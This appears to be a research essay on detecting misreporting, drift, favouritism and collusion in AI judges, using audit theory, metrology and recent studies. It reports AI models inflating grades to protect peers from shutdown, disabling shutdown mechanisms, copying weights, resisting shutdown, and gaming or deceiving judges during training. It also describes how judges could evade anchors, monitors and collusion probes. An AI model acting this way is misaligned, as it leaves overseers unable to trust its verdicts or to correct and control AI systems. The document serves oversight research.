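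Such cases are also the hardest to imitate. A convincing imitation of the final safety review before a major release would need the project's history, real files and messages from people the judge may have dealt with before. Conversely, Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that some tasks, such as custom-built scenarios for provoking bad behaviour, exist only as tests. These tasks have no ordinary version, so nobody can check good behaviour in the test against behaviour in use.

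The judge also has to recognise important cases if it is to save its misreports for them. Developers can make this harder by sending important and trivial work through the same channel without saying how they will use the grade. Suppose one verdict in 1,000 is worth 100 to the judge, the others are worth nothing, and it can't tell them apart. The average gain from a misreport is then 0.1 and the threshold falls to about 0.5%, so even light auditing would deter it. This works when the stakes depend on what happens to the grade afterwards, but it works poorly when the content reveals them, as it would if the judge were reviewing code for a system that monitors AI models.

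### Planted bait and tests designed by the person tested

Developers can also plant an opportunity to misreport, such as a well-hidden flaw in work from a system they suspect the judge of favouring. In *Screening p-hackers*, the economists Echenique and He (2024) propose a similar kind of bait for researchers who search a dataset for any variable that happens to match an outcome and then present it as a cause. The data's owner would add random noise before publishing. Some variables would then serve as bait, because they would match the outcome in the published data but fail a test on the original data.

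In their example, with 100 observations and 15% of the entries flipped, a variable that matches perfectly in the published data is bait 90% of the time. An informed researcher choosing between only two plausible causes fails the test about 1% of the time. Suppose a planted flaw distinguished strategic from honest judges equally well. If we began with a 10% suspicion that a judge was strategic, a single failure would raise it to 91%, and a single pass would lower it to about 1%.

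A planted flaw will probably work less well on strategic judges than the noise does on data-miners. The noise catches data-miners because they know nothing about the true cause, and Echenique and He stress that their method separates people by expertise, not motive. A strategic judge might know more about the planted flaw than the person who planted it. The data-miners also take the bait even when they know it is there, because the model doesn't penalise them for failing. A judge that could lose its position has a reason to hold back whenever an opportunity might be bait. Bait would then catch fewer strategic judges but deter more of them, provided they couldn't distinguish it from real opportunities. Reusing bait makes it easier to distinguish. In an earlier version of the model, the noise became less effective over time as data-miners gained access to past releases.

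In all these schemes the developer designs the test. *Organizing Data Analytics* (Alonso and Câmara, 2023) examines what happens when the person with a stake in the result designs it. In the paper's model, a manager who wants his firm to adopt his innovation designs a trial and reports the outcome, and an audit reveals the true outcome with some probability. If he faces a penalty only when caught, and the firm otherwise believes his report, he lies when the audit probability is below the same threshold, g/(g + L).

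For a fixed trial, more auditing can only help the firm. But if the manager expects a perfect audit, he designs a trial so lenient that an honest pass is barely good enough. Suppose 25% of innovations are good and the firm adopts one only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. The manager would choose a trial that passes every good innovation and one in nine bad ones. An innovation that passes is then exactly 75% likely to be good, so the firm gains nothing from the trial. With a less thorough audit, the firm has reason to doubt the manager's reports, so he has to offer a more informative trial to convince it. The best audit probability in this example is 80%.

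AI developers can usually design the checks themselves, so the warning doesn't mean they should audit less. It applies when they let a judge choose or write its own check items. They could then confirm that every reported result was accurate and still learn almost nothing about the judge. Alonso and Câmara find that the firm does better if someone else designs the trial, even someone with the same bias as the manager, because a designer who won't bear the cost of lying about the result is willing to choose a more demanding trial.

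## Physical drift and adversarial drift

The calculations about passed checks assumed that a judge's habits were fixed, but instruments can drift. The JCGM vocabulary defines *instrumental drift* as a continuous or incremental change in readings over time, caused by changes in the instrument's own metrological properties. A note to the entry excludes changes in readings caused by changes in the quantity being measured or in any recognised influence quantity.

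Suppose a kitchen scale showed 750 g for a bag of flour last month and shows 755 g today. If the scale's spring has weakened, the scale has drifted. If the flour has absorbed moisture, the bag is heavier and the scale is right. If the kitchen is warmer and the owner knows that warmth raises the reading, she can correct for the temperature.

### How laboratories watch for drift

To detect drift, a laboratory repeatedly measures the same stable object, called a check standard, and plots the results on a control chart. *Monitoring bias and long-term variability*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a kilogram check standard. Metrologists used readings from before 1985 to set limits three standard deviations either side of the average. The process then shifted slightly, but only a few later readings crossed the limits, and the shift was apparent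 only from the chart as a whole.

A second chart of the same data plotted a running average that gives recent readings more weight. An average varies less than a single reading, so its limits can be narrower, and the average crossed them repeatedly after 1986. NIST's *How are bias and variability controlled?* recommends such charts for quickly detecting changes of half to one standard deviation.

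Laboratories use these charts to decide which calibrations to trust and how often to recalibrate. NIST's *SOP 17* (2019) lets them treat a calibration as valid if the chart showed a stable process when they made it. Where NIST's *GMP 11* (2019) doesn't recommend a maximum interval between calibrations, the first interval can be the time that passes before a result falls outside the chart's warning limits without an apparent correctable cause.

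Both rules work well if the instrument changes slowly and if whatever affects ordinary work also affects the check standard. NIST therefore requires the check standard to match the workload items in type and geometry. A laboratory can draw it at random from the workload.

### AI judges that change with a new version

Many AI judges run on another company's servers, and that company can replace the model without notice. If a product's scores then fall, its developer can't tell whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current judge regrade a set of anchor items with fixed human labels at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so a shift in their scores points to a change in the judge.

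In Li's main set-up, a cheap judge scores every item and a stronger one scores a sample of about 30%. One monitor checks for falling quality. After every five items, the stronger judge also grades one of 200 anchors, and a second monitor compares the judge's score with the human label. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the quality monitor does, the method attributes the problem to the judge.

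The anchor monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit and keeps betting that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows a hundredfold and triggers an alarm is at most 1%. Li runs ten such tests on the main dataset, one in each direction for five qualities such as correctness, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10% however often the developer checks. The usual practice is to repeat a 5% significance test with each new observation. Each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, and this method raised false alarms in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing changed.

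Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items in which the judge changed after item 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores rose by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the replacement in all 60 streams of chatbot answers, with a median delay of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. The method never attributed the change to the product, but its main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge was unlikely to trigger it.

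In a harder test, the judge was given a stricter grading prompt. With the most generous time allowance, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. The product had also got worse in half of these streams, but the method doesn't report this because it stops relying on the main monitor once the judge has changed. The number of anchors also matters. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the method detected the Gemini replacement in only 4 of 60 streams, and it wrongly attributed a large artificial change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60.

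Li acknowledges that the human labels can go out of date and that pooling the anchors makes it harder to detect a change confined to one topic. A shift in the anchor scores shows that the judge has changed, but the judge can also change in ways that don't affect those scores.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines how well anchors represent other work. Old and new versions of several judges scored a fixed set of 348 machine-learning research proposals, 48 of which served as anchors. The main tests were preregistered. The table gives the average shifts in score, measured in standard deviations of the scores.

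| Change of judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (interval includes zero) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |

The anchors estimated the shift accurately for Qwen, overstated it for Gemma and Mistral, and understated it for GPT. The new Gemma was 0.80 stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so subtracting its average shift from every score would make some scores worse. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each.

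Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of fault. If a judge's scores have all moved together, developers can recalibrate it. If the ranking has changed, they should rescore the items, and if the judge no longer distinguishes good from bad, they shouldn't use it. An audit of about 200 calls on the anchors is meant to tell these cases apart, but Zhang and Yang settled its thresholds after seeing much of their data. They also describe three main version changes, too few to show how judges usually change.

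Mistral's new version replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but they estimate that this is only 14 percentage points more than when the same version scores every proposal twice.

Whether replacing a model counts as drift depends partly on how drift is defined. Replacement is closer to buying a new scale than to wearing out an old one, so it makes sense to calibrate again. Either way, the judge itself has changed, and anchors have a reasonable chance of revealing the change.

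### A quiet chart while live errors multiply

Suppose a developer regularly gives a judge 200 anchor items, and the judge has a steady error rate of 5% on them. Each check should find about 10 errors. If the errors are independent, their standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.1, so three-standard-deviation limits run from about 1 to 19. (On identical items a judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so the count would probably vary less.)

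The judge's error rate on live items then rises from 5% to 20%, for a reason that doesn't affect the anchors. Each check still finds about 10 errors, which is within the chart's limit. Under the rule in SOP 17, the developer could keep treating the calibration as valid, even though every 1,000 live verdicts would contain about 200 errors instead of 50. If the change had also affected the anchors, the next check would have found about 40 errors, far above the limit.

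*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) gives a partial real example. Changing a judge's written grading criteria shifted its preferences on the work of interest, while its accuracy on a fixed benchmark held up.

Adversarial drift is an increase in a judge's errors during use, caused by a goal or by optimisation against the judge. The increase may not appear on check items. The term can refer to at least four different processes, most of which do not meet the vocabulary's definition of instrumental drift.

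### Systems that learn to exploit an unchanged judge

Developers often train a model to produce answers that a judge scores highly. If the judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer, training can make those answers more common. This isn't instrumental drift, because the judge itself doesn't change.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, demonstrated the process on grade-school maths problems. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without an answer key and then trained towards the ones it had accepted. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20%.

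Before training, the judge passed 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. With those rates, the correction formula converts the final pass rate of 93.8% into an estimated accuracy of (0.938 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651) = 92%. A developer who calibrated the judge before training would therefore have overestimated accuracy by a factor of more than four.

The same model wrote and graded the answers, so training could also have changed how it graded. To test this, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge grade the answers to 128 problems. The copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so most of the increase came from changes in the answers. Testing the frozen judge on any fixed set of anchors would have revealed no drift, because the judge had not changed. The inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key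 instead of for the judge's approval.

The judge's error can also grow without any change in the system. In a test on programming problems, Zhou selected the program the judge rated highest from a set of candidates. With a single candidate, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 20 percentage points. With 16 candidates, the excess was 59 points, although the selected programs were hardly more likely to work.

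These figures come from conditions that favour exploitation. Zhou made the maths model answer without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason and got 84% right, the gap was only 9 percentage points. With a different model, Gemma 3 12B, three of five training runs showed inflation.

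Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a good score on a fixed check protects a judge. They used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference and trained smaller judges to imitate it. On an agreement scale where 100 is perfect, a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning reached 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9.

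The fixed check therefore slightly favoured the larger judge, but models trained against that judge ended up with near-perfect scores from it and falling scores from the reference. Models trained against the smaller, reasoning judge also scored well with the reference. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these models and found that it had learned to deceive the reference as well. It also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A developer who audits one judge with a stronger AI judge could therefore miss a problem that a person reading the outputs might notice.

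Optimisation doesn't always find such errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model using a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Across 25,600 answers per run, the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. We can't tell from this result how the judge would fare against a more capable model.

### Judges retrained on the answers they grade

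*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a model in training can start to produce kinds of answers that a fixed judge does not grade reliably. An obvious remedy is to update the judge too. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) does this with answers from the current version of the model being graded. As that model improves, its answers become closer in quality, and a judge trained on earlier answers may not distinguish them well.

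Updating the judge this way gives the graded system some influence over it. If the system has learned to write convincing wrong answers and they are labeled correct in the training data, the judge will learn to accept them. This fits the vocabulary's definition of instrumental drift because the judge's own properties change step by step. The definition doesn't depend on what causes the change or on whether anyone benefits.

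In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge that adapted alongside the system it graded improved from 92.61% to 93.95% on RM-Bench, a fixed test of judges. This is good evidence against a general decline, but a fixed test can miss new errors in the system's latest answers. The reward-hacking survey reports that judges that learn only from signals the model generates itself often fail to become reliable, and that outside human preference data is still necessary.

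### Judges that misgrade only some of their work

A judge might also grade carefully whenever it thinks someone is checking and misgrade at other times. No one appears to have shown an AI judge doing this in ordinary use. If the judge has behaved this way since its approval, it has not drifted. Similarly, the Mepco pumps gave short measure from the day someone reprogrammed them, and their accuracy at five gallons never declined.

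If developers recognised the judge's belief about being checked as an influence quantity, the vocabulary's note would explicitly exclude its effects from drift. Drift would occur if repeated retraining strengthened the judge's habit of scoring differently when it believes it is being checked, but a chart of its scores on anchor items would not show this drift if the judge recognised the items.

Hiding the right answers wouldn't help much. ASTM's *D6299*, a standard for monitoring laboratory measurements, defines a blind submission as one that doesn't reveal the expected value to the analyst. That prevents the analyst from steering towards the expected result, but the analyst can still take extra care, as many of the blood-lead laboratories seem to have done.

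A judge that waits for an important case before it misreports is also hypothetical. Its misreporting wouldn't be drift either, because its disposition would have been the same all along.

### When more frequent checks help

Shortening the calibration interval helps only if the checks can detect the change. Suppose the judge changes at a random moment, checks take place every T days, and each later check has a probability p of revealing the change. Then:

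average delay before detection = T × (1/p − 1/2)

If p, the chance that a single check flags the change, is 0.5, monthly checks take 45 days on average to detect it and weekly checks take about 10. If the change never affects the check items, p is no higher than the false-alarm rate, and extra checks mostly produce more false alarms. The rule in GMP 11 could make things worse, because a chart that never leaves its warning limits would justify a long interval.

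| What happens | Would checking the same anchors more often help? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems learn to exploit an unchanged judge | No | Trusted labels on the systems' latest answers |
| Retraining changes the judge | Yes, if the change affects the anchors | Anchors graded after every update, with some fresh labels |
| The judge misgrades work it thinks is unchecked | No, if it recognises the anchors | Random audits of verdicts it has already given |
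| The judge waits for an important case | No | Independent review before anyone acts on the verdict |

Frequent checks are useful for systems trained against a judge if each check uses new answers. The inflation in Zhou's experiment took at most two rounds of training, of up to 96 steps each, so a monthly check could easily have missed it entirely. The timing can also be hard to predict. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, scores from the reference rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the models had found an effective way to deceive it. Checks in the first few hundred steps would have given little warning.

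A developer should also be suspicious of rising scores. Li's main monitor raises an alarm only when scores fall, so a system that had learned to exploit the judge would appear to be improving.

A modest number of fresh labels can be enough to detect a large rise in the error rate. In the example with 200 anchors, suppose the developer also audits 50 random live verdicts. At a 5% error rate she expects 2.5 errors, and the upper control limit is about 7. If the live error rate rises to 20%, the number of errors in a single audit has an 81% chance of exceeding that limit. She still needs the anchors, because with fresh items alone she can't tell whether the judge or the work has changed.

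If the audit finds more errors while the anchors stay steady, she can give the same answers, with the same surrounding text, to an archived copy of the original judge. If the copy makes the same mistakes, the judge probably hasn't changed. It may always have been weak on such answers, or lenient when it didn't detect a check. Resubmitting the answers as check items can help distinguish these explanations.

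If a judge waits before giving a false verdict, an audit may find that verdict only after someone has acted on it. Developers could instead require a separate review of every verdict that would be hard to reverse. They could also try changing the judge's method, as Zhou did by making a judge write its own solution before comparing it with the submitted answer. This reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to about 1%. The method works against convincing mistakes when the judge can solve the problem itself, but it wouldn't stop a judge that knew the right answer and chose to report something else.

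## When judges agree because they share errors, favour each other or collude

A developer who doubts one judge can consult several and act only when they agree. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of the faults in a set of programs. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Suppose instead that half of each judge's misses have one shared cause, such as a kind of bug that none of them learned to spot. All three then miss the same 5% of faults. Each judge must also miss about 5.3% of the remaining faults to bring its total to 10%. If those other misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a fault is:

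0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%

Suppose each judge misses 10% of faults, and a shared weakness makes all of them miss the same 5%. The chance that three judges all miss a fault is then about 5%, which is 50 times the figure for independent judges, and adding more judges with the same weakness would not bring it below 5%. If one program in ten has a fault and the judges never raise false alarms, a program that a single judge passes has a 1.1% chance of being faulty. Approval from three independent judges lowers that chance to about 0.01%, but approval from three judges with the shared weakness lowers it only to 0.55%.

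### Four causes of agreement

Judges may agree because they are right, because they learned the same mistakes in training, because they favour work from their own model family, or because they coordinate. The verdicts can look the same in every case, so developers need evidence other than the verdicts to tell the causes apart.

| Cause of agreement | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The verdicts are correct | Trusted answers confirm them |
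| Shared errors | The judges make the same mistakes on the same items, whichever model wrote the work |
| Favouritism | The mistakes favour particular models, and a judge makes them even when it is the only judge |
| Coordination | A judge's mistakes depend on what it expects the other judges to do |

An experimenter can separate shared errors from favouritism by planting the same fault in work by several models and checking whether the judges miss it more often in some models' work. To separate favouritism from coordination, the experimenter can tell a judge that the other votes come from simple programs with no stake in the result. A judge that favours its own family should continue to do so, while one that misreports only when it expects other judges' support should stop. As with stated stakes, this works only if the judge believes the prompt.

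### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models gave the same answer on average 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

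Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and other shared features. Judges may therefore become less independent as they become more accurate.

Random choice is a weak baseline because a tempting wrong option would attract even unrelated models. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that preserved each model's tendency to pick particular wrong options. It found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors, but the sample was small and exploratory, and a comparison with only 12 shared wrong answers was not statistically significant. Shared errors are a problem for a developer who relies on a panel of judges, whether the models or the questions cause them.

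Shared mistakes can distort a comparison between systems when a judge uses its own answers as the key. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly, and a weaker system answers 60% correctly, all of them questions the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 20% of the questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the system gains 12 points and scores 72%. Now suppose a stronger system answers 95% correctly, is wrong only where the judge is wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60% of the questions it misses. It gains 3 points from those answers, but the judge rejects its correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong, so it scores 80 + 3 = 83%. The measured gap between the two systems is 11 points, while the true gap is 35. Kim and colleagues also found in their data that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more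 accurate ones.

Several studies have measured what this does to panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one statement follows from or best explains others, using items that 100 people had each annotated. The nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. A standard formula for votes that are all equally correlated gives a sense of why:

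effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.39, nine judges count as 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number would count as only 2.6. In the opening example, the correlation is about 0.47, so the three judges count as 1.5.

A panel can do worse than one good judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the others.

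*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 items on which a judge called Jev was confident and wrong. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong one, which suggests that a second opinion may not catch confident mistakes. However, the study counts a verdict as wrong when it differs from the dataset's label, and some of those labels may be wrong, especially where every judge confidently contradicts them.

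### Preference for a judge's own family

A judge may score its own answers highly because they are good, so a test for favouritism needs an outside standard. *Play Favorites* (2025) used human scores and found that GPT models and Claude Sonnet 3.5 strongly overrated their own answers, that Llama 3 8B underrated its own, and that the effect was small for the other models. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their own families. Judges tend to favour longer answers, but controlling for length made almost no difference to the results.

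*Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied panels that choose the better of two answers. Each of the four model families tested favoured its own members, even after the study corrected for measurement error. Much of the effect was associated with how probable the judge found the text. Language models can assign a probability to any text, and they tend to assign a high one to text by related models. A judge may therefore prefer related models' answers because the wording is familiar, without identifying who wrote them.

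Family preference can also arise from shared errors alone. In the study by Kim and colleagues, some judges greatly overrated models from their own company on multiple-choice questions, where writing style played no part. They accepted the wrong answers they would have given themselves.

Changing the stated author of a fixed text separates favouritism based on identity from favouritism caused by familiar wording or shared mistakes. The wording and mistakes stay the same, so only a judge that responds to the stated author should change its score. Anthropic's test of this kind, described earlier, found very little favouritism in Claude Mythos Preview. Recent judges may therefore favour related models mainly because of familiar wording and shared mistakes, although one developer's test of its own models can't establish this for other developers' models.

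### Judges that protect the model they grade

A judge could produce all of these results without responding to what will happen to the system it grades. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML, 2026), Potter and colleagues studied what models do when faithful work would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, took some action to protect the other model without being asked.

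Four of the six tasks involved grading. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, describes them in detail. In one, the model read a year of financial data about another AI agent, its "peer", and graded the peer from A to C. Under company guidelines, a C would trigger shutdown, and the figures warranted a C. In another, the model marked 20 of the peer's responses, and the company would shut down any agent whose average fell below a threshold, such as 80%. Accurate marking would have put the peer below the threshold. A third task added a settings file that the model could edit to disable the shutdown, but was otherwise the same marking exercise.

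The model also received a summary of its past dealings with the peer. In the version for "good" peers, the two had played 47 rounds of games that tested trust, and the peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. "Neutral" peers scored 5.2 and "bad" peers 2.1. By default, the peer's name placed it in the same family as the model.

To measure inflation, the researchers compared how often the model gave its peer a passing grade with and without a mention of the shutdown policy. If a model passed the peer in 40% of runs with the policy and 10% without it, the inflation rate would be 30%. The subtraction removes ordinary generosity and honest marking errors.

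The fourth grading task, which also used the peer's responses, tested whether the inflation depended on supervision. In the monitored version, the model read that people would review its decisions and that evaluators who graded inaccurately faced retraining or replacement. In the unmonitored version, it read that the process ran without human oversight. A judge that inflates grades more in the unmonitored version fails the transfer condition. But only the monitored version included a warning against inaccurate grading, so a model could have graded more accurately there because its instructions were clearer.

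Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers correct, reasoning that this would lift the peer above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do work that would shut the peer down. The highest rates Kahn reports are for actions other than inflating a score. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a good peer in 99.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. These figures can't serve as error rates for an AI judge, because a model may not falsify scores at the same rate as it disables shutdown mechanisms or copies weights.

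The grading results also don't establish the motive. The follow-up varied the company's name, the peer's model family, the instructions and the kind of past interaction, but it had no condition in which a high score caused the shutdown. It therefore can't distinguish protection of the peer from general leniency. But general leniency is a poor explanation for copying weights, because those tasks involved no grading.

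### How far the results generalise

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, repeated the experiments on five of the models. It confirmed that the models protected peers, and generally protected good peers more, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, so the model behind the service may have changed.

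The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested showed no significant difference between human and AI peers. This suggests that the behaviour isn't a loyalty specific to AI systems, but a single comparison could miss a moderate preference for AI peers. With 50 runs per condition and rates near 50%, the 95% interval around the difference extends about 20 points either way.

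Every scenario was artificial. The fictional company made the link between score and shutdown explicit, and the system prompt encouraged the model to read a memory file that contained little except its relationship with the peer. An AI judge in ordinary use would rarely have such a history with the system it grades. The follow-up did reproduce the weight copying in two commonly used agent programs, with real servers instead of simulated ones. Even there, the weight file consisted almost entirely of zeros. Agents that inspected it closely discovered this in 16 cases, but the researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result.

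Prompt wording has a large effect on related behaviour. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research on models that blackmailed or deceived people to avoid being shut down. This behaviour almost disappeared when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the model's goal. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which resistance varied with how clearly the prompt told the model to allow shutdown and where that instruction appeared.

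Dawn Song, who led the original peer-preservation research, told Kahn that its prompts did not stress the model's goals. The prompts did include a standard passage that told the model to keep working and said it needed no permission to complete its task. The follow-up calls this passage "agency-eliciting" and tests the models without it. Song also said her team doesn't know why the behaviour occurs. Possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of training text and safety training that has taught models too broad an idea of harm.

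Models also differ in how they respond to shutdown decisions. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models such decisions about themselves and about a peer, and sorted the models into three groups: those that overrode the decision, those that openly refused and those that complied fully. The full compliance suggests that training a capable model does not inevitably lead it to protect other models, which matters to a developer choosing a judge.

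### Regard for other models

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied a possible motive for protecting other models. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. They placed five models in seven settings and looked for behaviour consistent with this disposition, such as comforting another agent after a hostile code review or giving up places in a queue so that another agent could finish its work.

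Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard overall and GPT-5.5 the least. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own families better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse. Averaged across the settings, these differences reached 13 percentage points. The experiment labelled each recipient with its identity, so familiar wording alone does not easily explain the differences. These results are a reason to withhold the author's identity from a judge, though the judge may still recognise the style of a model from its own family.

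A model that comforts another agent would not necessarily falsify that agent's score. Cassel and colleagues warn that welfare regard could give one model a reason to shield another from oversight, but say that nobody has shown that such regard is connected to collusion in current models. They also measured only apparent regard. A model may share resources because cooperation helps with its own task, rather than out of regard for the other agent.

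In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a message board and attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and attributed some agents' participation partly to a general inclination to help their peers. The incident is evidence that current agents can coordinate in ways their developers did not intend, but those agents exchanged messages, which judges in a panel may have no way to do.

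### How judges could coordinate without communicating

Proficiency-testing rules forbid laboratories to discuss their results before the deadline, but AI judges with a common goal might be able to coordinate without any discussion. Each would have to recognise which verdict served the goal and expect that enough of the others would give it too. Recognising the verdict is easy when there are only two options and all the judges want the same system to pass.

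The second step is harder if developers review every split verdict. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a judge gains 1 when a false pass succeeds and loses 19 when a review exposes it. In a panel of three, it expects to profit from a false pass only if the other two are more than 95% likely to both pass the work. If they decide independently, each must be at least 97.5% likely to do so. A single judge of uncertain loyalty could therefore deter the rest. But three copies of one model might expect each other to reason alike, and a judge that stood to gain 100 instead of 1 would need each of the others to be only about 40% likely to pass the work.

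Expectations matter less if the person checking the work would rather not expose its errors. *Collusive and Adversarial Replication* (2023) models a researcher who may report a false discovery and a replicator who decides whether to check the paper. Checking has a cost, and the replicator earns a reward for confirming a true result and a larger one for exposing a false result. But replicators also benefit, to varying degrees, when the researcher's work succeeds. Those whose interests are closely tied to the researcher's prefer not to check, and the researcher knows this, so the two can collude without exchanging messages or promises.

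Let β be the share of claimed discoveries that would be true if the researcher always claimed one, χ the reward for confirming a result, κ the cost of checking and ρ the overall closeness of the field. With the reward for exposing a false result set at 1, the chance that a replicator checks is:

[(β(χ − κ) + (1 − β)(1 − κ)) / 2]^ρ

For example, let β be 0.5, χ 0.6 and κ 0.2. When ρ is 1, replicators check 30% of papers, and 35% of all papers are false and remain unexposed. When ρ is 3, they check only 2.7%, and the share of unexposed false papers rises to 49%. (Both figures assume that novelty is valuable enough for the researcher to keep misreporting.)

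An AI judge normally has to give a verdict, so it can't opt out as the replicator does, but it could examine the work carelessly or keep quiet about a fault. Its false verdicts would look like ordinary mistakes. In the model, random audits by an outsider who must check the paper always reduce the number of unexposed false results. Auditing 20% of papers in the closely connected field would lower the figure from 49% to 39%, even if researchers continued to misreport. This result depends on the outsider reporting what the check finds, and a second judge with the same interests as the first could not be relied on to do that.

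### Detecting collusion

Colluding agents may leave little trace in what they write. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, therefore used probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They trained the probes on simulated committees in which some agents had secret instructions to collude, then tested them on blackjack games in which agents passed hidden signals about the cards. For each of four open-weight models, the best method separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples, detected only 11 of 20 colluding games.

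The probes' training on instructed collusion carried over only partly, so they worked less well on collusion that nobody had instructed. A probe could be especially useful in one such environment, where only 2 of 229 colluding episodes contained any explicit mention of the coordination.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, give reasons to distrust the near-perfect scores. In simulated committees, a rule that only checked whether agents had voted for the colluders' preferred option reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote. Such a rule would not help someone relying on a panel of judges, because it requires knowing which verdict the colluders wanted, and an honest judge may vote the same way.

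Their second test added agents that were instructed to collude but refused. The published probe method could not distinguish these from colluders (AUROC 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5). Another published detector flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders. Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe seemed to separate the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input. These detectors had mostly learned to recognise the instruction, which judges that colluded on their own initiative would not have received.

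The decision to collude can still be detected to some extent when agents aren't told to collude. When agents with identical prompts chose freely whether to do so, a probe trained on their choices reached an AUROC of 0.73, which is too weak for routine use. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest groups, it caught 45% of attempts. If one group in 1,000 were colluding, only about 4% of the groups it flagged would be colluding. Detection worked much better when researchers had trained a collusive goal into the agents' weights, with an AUROC of 0.995 in a preregistered test. This case is closest to a judge that acquired a goal in training, though a goal that researchers install deliberately may be easier to detect than one that develops unnoticed.

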